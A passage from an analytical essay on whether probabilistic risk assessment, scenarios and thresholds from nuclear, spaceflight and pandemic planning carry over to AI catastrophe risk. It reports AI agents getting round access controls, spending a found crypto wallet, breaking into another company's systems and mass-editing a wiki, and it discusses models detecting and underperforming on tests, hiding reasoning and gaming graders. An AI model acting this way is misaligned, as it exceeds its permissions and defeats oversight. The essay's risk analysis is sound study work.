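Developers may have done more in private. Under the code, they send their full risk reports to the European Commission's AI Office, but they must publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce the risk. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any developer has produced a model as detailed as SaferAI's.

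Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The code instead lets each developer decide how much risk to accept. In American aviation, the regulator sets the limit. Failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours.

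## How each method fails, and which practices carry over to AI

People who model AI catastrophe borrow methods from fields whose results can already be checked. The table compares the main assessments in those fields, along with two sets of AI forecasts.

| What was assessed | Method | Size of the risk | Path | Ranking of dangers | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors, 1975 | PRA | Probably several times too low | Right on small leaks and operator error, wrong on fire | Mostly right | Plant owners did, the NRC slowly |
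| Fukushima Unit 1, 2010 | PRA | Far too low | Missed floods | Wrong | No, the low figure reassured people |
| Tsunami at Fukushima, 2008 | One scenario | Height nearly right, no probability | Right | None given | TEPCO asked for more study |
| Space Shuttle, from 1989 | PRA | About right | Right on debris and heat shield, wrong on the part hit | Useful | Partly, but foam kept falling |
| Large asteroids, 1990s | Craters and telescope counts | Number about twice too high | Untested | Right to put large ones first | Yes, astronomers found most of them |
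| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | Orbit calculation | Consistent with later data | Right | Not needed | Yes, at agreed thresholds |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Expert judgement | 2 to 20%, not refuted | No pandemic came | None given | Yes, on very little evidence |
| British pandemic risks, 2017 | Worst-case scenarios | Influenza large enough, other new diseases far too small | Wrong kind of virus | Pandemics rightly near the top | Partly |
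| Pandemic exercises, 2016–2019 | Tabletop exercises | Not estimated | Right on shortages and confusion | None given | Mostly too late |
| Kansas laboratory, 2010 and 2012 | PRA | Unknown, estimates 1,000-fold apart | Untested | Doubtful | Yes, DHS improved the design |
| Oil supply, 1972–1973 | Several scenarios | Highest price about half the real one | Right cause, wrong trigger | None given | About a third of Shell's decision centres |
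| AI progress, 2022 tournament | Elicited probabilities | Progress underestimated | Not asked | Not yet testable | Unclear |
| *AI 2027* | Scenario | 70 to 90% of the predicted pace by August 2026 | Right so far on coding agents | None given | Unclear |

Estimates of a risk's size were most accurate where analysts could count similar events, such as earlier rocket failures or craters. Whether anyone acted on an estimate had little to do with its accuracy. DHS improved its laboratory because of estimates that reviewers rejected, while TEPCO had an almost correct estimate of tsunami height but built nothing in response. Most of these cases are famous, so the share of correct estimates among them doesn't show how often the methods succeed in general.

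### How PRA fails

A missing path is the most damaging fault in a PRA, because the total can be far too low even if every number in it is correct. TEPCO left out floods, and DHS's analysts left out power failures. Analysts can also miss a path that runs through several systems, where each failure makes the next one worse. Sornette and colleagues compared PRA results with 99 nuclear accidents and incidents from 1952 to 2009 that had killed someone or cost more than $50,000. In that record, the chance that an event cost at least S dollars was

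P(cost ≥ S) = C / S^0.7,

where C is a constant, so raising the cost tenfold made an event only five times rarer. The PRA curve fell much faster and understated the frequency of events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about a hundred.

Their explanation is that accidents cascade. If each stage of an accident has a one-in-five chance of leading to another, and each stage does ten times the damage of the one before, the costs roughly follow the formula above. An event tree can include such a cascade, but only if the analyst thinks of every link. The comparison is rough, because the 99 events came from many kinds of nuclear facility and the PRA curve was for 100 reactors.

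Wrongly assuming that safeguards fail independently also usually makes the total probability too low. Fouchier multiplied the effects of his safeguards as if they were independent, and so did the modellers who put the chance of losing control of AI at 12.8 per cent. Analysts rarely know how often safeguards fail together, but they could publish one total that assumes safeguards fail independently and another that assumes they always fail together, so that readers can see how much the assumption changes the result.

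Readers often remember a total risk estimate and forget its uncertainty, as happened with the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study. Sornette and colleagues note that specialists have long treated PRA mainly as a way to discuss safety measures with one another, and do not think it gives the true risk. Politicians and insurers sometimes use the totals anyway. Printing a range helps little if the range leaves out the largest uncertainties, as the narrow range around the 12.8 per cent did.

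### How scenarios fail

Officials who write one scenario to decide how much to prepare can end up preparing for that scenario alone, as Britain did with influenza. A single severe scenario is enough to calculate how many hospital beds a country needs, but a plan has to work in several different scenarios.

Scenarios without probabilities are also a poor guide to spending. Suppose a government can afford one of two precautions. The first would prevent £5 billion of damage in scenario A, and the second would prevent £1 billion in scenario B. If B is ten times as likely as A, the second prevents twice as much damage on average. Officials who have only the two scenarios will probably choose the precaution against the more alarming one.

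Planners have trouble improving when their scenarios cannot be shown to be wrong. Shell's scenario sets often covered opposite outcomes, so nobody could tell from the results whether the planners' judgement was getting better. *AI 2027* was easier to learn from because it gave dates and quantities, which let its forecasters measure within a year how far off they were.

### Sponsors and unused warnings

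Whoever pays for an assessment often wants a particular answer, whichever method the analysts use. The AEC wanted to suppress an alarming estimate of deaths, DHS wanted to build its laboratory, and Shell gained if governments worried about oil supplies. This can bias results even if nobody falsifies anything, because an analyst who rechecks unwelcome results more often than welcome ones will miss more of the errors that favor the welcome answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call this expectation bias and note that it can affect a technology's opponents too. Both sides could bring this bias to assessments of AI, since developers assess their own products and some of their critics have spent years arguing that those products could kill everyone.

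Warnings are also easy to ignore when nobody has decided how to respond to them. TEPCO's managers had no rule for how to act on their wave calculation, so they could ask for more study. In 1976 Sencer attached a decision to his warning, but he did not say what evidence would reverse it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg were mainly concerned with a problem that affects even an unbiased assessment. An assessment that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance only if its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

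P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious error. Suppose also that, if it does, the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure.

The answer depends heavily on P(X|not A), for which there is rarely any evidence. If it were 1 in 10, the total would be about 1 in 10,000, and if it were one in a million, the total would be two in a billion. The formula shows that a published figure of one in a billion is hard to believe without a separate reason to think the danger is small, but it does not provide a better estimate.

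A 1-in-1,000 chance of serious error is also a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a model of medical journals, that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised like the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Outside reviewers found serious faults in the Reactor Safety Study, in a PRA of the shuttle and in both assessments of the Kansas laboratory. Those assessments were controversial, but an AI risk model would be too.

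Their main example is particle accelerators, which some people feared might create a black hole or a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. An influential safety argument for one American accelerator put the risk from such matter below two in a billion per year, but the argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong. Five years after the machine started, two researchers found a flaw in the argument, corrected it and obtained an even lower bound on the risk.

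*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a catastrophe. When a figure is that small, the chance that the argument behind it is wrong matters far more than the figure. A better defence of the collider used three arguments, each of which would still hold if the others failed. If each had a 1-in-100 chance of being wrong and their errors were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Shared assumptions would make joint failure more likely, just as shared causes do for diesel generators.

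A regulator could have applied the same formula to Fukushima before the accident. By the strictest count, the world had seen two meltdowns in about 14,000 reactor-years, or one per 7,000 reactor-years. If the regulator had allowed a 1-in-10 chance that TEPCO's argument was flawed and that Unit 1 was as likely to melt down as the average reactor, the estimate would have been at least 1 in 70,000 a year, about 370 times TEPCO's figure.

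The correction matters less for the larger probabilities that people give for AI catastrophe, and it can raise or lower them. Suppose the argument behind a 5 per cent estimate has an even chance of being wrong. The corrected estimate would be 2.5 per cent if the risk were zero when the argument is wrong, and 12.5 per cent if it were 20 per cent. The formula is a stronger objection to a developer's claim that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million.

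### Counting near misses

The NRC can estimate accident rates from precursors because reactor operators must report them, the number of reactor-years is known, and a PRA estimates the chance that each event would have led to an accident. AI developers have recently started publishing comparable events. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of agents doing things their developers had not authorised. In one, a model got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet it found online to make a payment, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

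The NRC's sum can be applied to the 19 cases, which took place between January and 6 October. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes over those nine months was 0.000019, and if each had a 1-in-1,000 chance, it was 0.019. Both probabilities are invented, because there is no accepted model of which further failures would have turned a data theft into a catastrophe. Choosing between them changes the result a thousandfold, while finding twice as many cases would only double it.

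The count is also unreliable. The four cases OpenAI added that week all dated from June, but it had learned of three only in August or September. Most of the 19 happened in May or June. Agents may have behaved worst then, or OpenAI may have searched those months hardest after models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July.

Outsiders have found incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that its agents had made to a German coding wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". A frequency estimate has to include repeated events, even if their similarity may be a good enough reason not to write a separate report on each. Investigators then traced the agents to more websites.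 ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* puts the number at ten, while Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) puts it at 12 or more.

Two independent searches would make it possible to estimate how many incidents both had missed. Suppose outsiders found 12 incidents, six of which were among OpenAI's 19. Half of the outsiders' finds would then be on OpenAI's list, which suggests that the list contains about half of all incidents, or

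19 × 12 / 6 = 38 in total.

The true number would probably be higher, because conspicuous incidents are easier for both groups to find. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake.

Disclosure is still largely voluntary. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track and publish such cases. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki edits do not clearly fit either category.

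*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases from several developers in which an AI agent knowingly acted against its user's intention. It grades each case by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. This is roughly like counting the safeguards that remained, and is the closest thing in these reports to the NRC's method. In five cases the agent did something that could have fooled a user who looked closely, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence.

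However, the 44 cases cannot be used to estimate how often incidents occur. The compilers chose 18 from their own tests as the most interesting of a larger number. Another 21 came from documents that Anthropic publishes with its models, so a developer that reports more will look more dangerous. The compilers say they cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* describes another study, which found nearly 700 cases of AI systems ignoring instructions in real use and a fivefold rise in reports between October 2025 and March 2026. But if people also gave agents five times as much work over those months, the rate per task did not change. Calculating that rate would require someone to publish how many tasks agents perform, as the nuclear industry publishes reactor-years.

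So investigators can already learn from individual near misses, but they cannot yet turn them into a probability of catastrophe. Investigation also works better than estimating failure rates when designs change quickly. The model that used the wallet had a successor by the time OpenAI disclosed the case, so its failure rate was out of date. A cause in the training process may persist from one model to the next. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks automated graders may have rewarded earlier agents for cheating that the graders failed to notice, and a developer could repeat that mistake with every new model.

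### Ranking contributors to risk

The tile study worked because it could divide the shuttle's surface into zones and include every one. TEPCO's ranking failed because it left out floods. For AI, analysts come closest to a complete list with cyber attacks, whose usual steps are well catalogued.

Human attackers make rankings less stable, because they can respond to a repair. Suppose an attacker can try one of three routes into a company, with success rates of 30, 25 and 20 per cent. If attackers chose at random, blocking the best route would lower their average success from 25 to 15 per cent, assuming a third of them still tried it and failed. But an attacker who knows the rates will switch from the best route to the next best, so blocking it lowers the chance of success only from 30 to 25 per cent. Shuttle tiles do not respond to repairs in this way, but an AI system trying to get round a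 safeguard might. Analysts should therefore recalculate the ranking after each repair, assuming that the attacker knows about it.

### Outside review

Reviewers improved the Reactor Safety Study and the Kansas assessments because they could examine the calculations and had no stake in the result. In Kansas they also had leverage, because Congress was withholding the construction money. These conditions don't depend on the technology, so outside review should be one of the easier practices to apply to AI, and it has already begun. Two independent firms published technical reports on the July attack on Hugging Face on the same day as OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

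Reviewing a risk estimate is harder, because there may be no estimate to review. OpenAI states in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, but that its approach is at an early stage. A former ExxonMobil risk assessor wrote in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* that they knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk while a second tries to show that the danger is real, with each then criticising the other's work. AI companies could do this before every major release, but the second team would need access to the model and enough time to use it.

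### Updating with operating experience

Experience improved reactor PRAs because the same plants ran for decades and their failures were usually visible. AI models change within months, and copies of one model share the same flaws, so they do not fail independently. Even if an AI system's tasks were independent, completing a million of them without a catastrophe would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the catastrophe rate was below about three per million tasks. At that rate, a system that performs a billion tasks a year could still cause about 3,000 catastrophes a year.

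Laboratory tests cannot fill the gap. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, and proposes finding them from users' responses. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* adds that short tests may miss behaviour that develops over a long task. Researchers have also found that leading models can often detect when they are being tested, so a clean test record may partly result from that detection.

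The reliability engineer in MIRI's article distinguishes an evident failure, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from a hidden one, such as a flat spare tyre in the boot. Operators find and repair evident failures. But if developers train an AI to pass tests for deception, it may learn to deceive without being caught, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. Fortune reports that OpenAI has already found that the written reasoning of its Astra model reveals much less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

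Experience with the safeguards around a model may stay useful longer than experience with the model itself. A company might use the same monitoring software and access controls with several generations of AI, and could record how often each one fails. After its incidents, OpenAI blocked models from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring. Failures of those measures would be worth counting even if the models kept changing, though an old record could understate how often the measures would fail with a more capable model.

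### Several contrasting scenarios

This practice carries over to AI best, because scenarios need neither failure records nor a stable design. But planners have to vary the assumptions that determine which response would work. For a pandemic, one such assumption is whether people spread the virus before they have symptoms. For AI, it might be whether a dangerous system's written reasoning can be trusted, or whether the danger comes from the system itself or from someone using it. A plan to read an AI's reasoning for signs of deception would work in some of these scenarios and fail in others.

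Officials would also have to test the same plan against every scenario and revise it when it failed. Britain's five AI scenarios were written for this use. Human attackers may deliberately choose a method that nobody has rehearsed, so the scenarios should include some in which the main safeguard has already failed. Forecasters should state their probabilities before the exercise, because imagining detailed scenarios can inflate them, as it did for Tetlock's experts.

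### Thresholds that trigger action

The asteroid thresholds worked because astronomers could measure the probability of an impact, several services calculated it separately, and any impact was years away. It was clear when 2024 YR4 had passed 1 per cent. AI companies' thresholds are harder to apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company cannot wait for that to happen, so it has to act on a model's abilities or behaviour. After the July attack, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* that experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines.

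A model that performs worse when it recognises a test could score below a threshold that its actual abilities exceed. Jackson and colleagues add that setting a limit requires a cautious upper estimate of the risk, which risk models that give only a lower bound cannot supply. A company could allow for both problems by setting its threshold for action well below the level it considers dangerous. It could also act on events that are easier to observe, such as an agent getting past an access control.

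OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop, by pausing training of Astra for two weeks and putting a larger run on hold while it added safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi that it was "a good time to slow down". A threshold agreed in advance could also have specified what evidence would allow training to resume, which is the question Alexander asked about the swine flu vaccine.

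### The case against using PRA for AI

The best argument against transferring PRA to AI is that the method needs a list of possible failures made in advance. Jackson and colleagues say this suits machines with well-understood parts, but AI systems work in open-ended settings, reason in ways their developers cannot follow, and can produce errors that look like good answers. An advanced AI might also look for gaps in its safeguards. The safeguards would then not fail at random, and their past failure rates would be a poor guide to future ones.

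On this view, a number could do harm by making an unknown risk look measured, as TEPCO's did. MIRI's reliability engineer argues that a mature industry would not begin an operation whose safety it could not establish. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. In a 2023 survey, AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5 to 10 per cent. Anyone who accepts Compton's limit can see without a detailed PRA that 5 per cent is too high, and even an estimate a thousand times lower would exceed the limit.

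*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the lack of objective probabilities is a matter of degree. It compares AI with the decision to launch Challenger, which was also made without large statistical trials, and argues that people who must choose have to use rough, disputed estimates. The shuttle's engineers could draw on nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, which weakens the comparison. But the paper is right that continuing to build AI is a choice, and that refusing to estimate the risk does not make that choice safer.

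This justifies using rough probabilities, but not trusting a PRA's total. The objection is convincing against any PRA meant to estimate the total probability of an AI catastrophe, since nobody can list all the paths to one. It is much weaker against a PRA of one defined system, such as the controls that keep a model off the internet, because engineers can list that system's parts, test them, and hire people to attack them. The result would still depend on the attacker's capability, so the assessment would have to be repeated for each new model.

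Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements for the outcomes they consider unacceptable. AI developers cannot yet guarantee how a model will behave, because they do not design its internal workings piece by piece, but they can set fixed requirements for its surroundings. For example, they could bar models from the live internet during training without estimating what a model would do there, and use a small PRA to estimate how often the controls enforcing that rule would fail.
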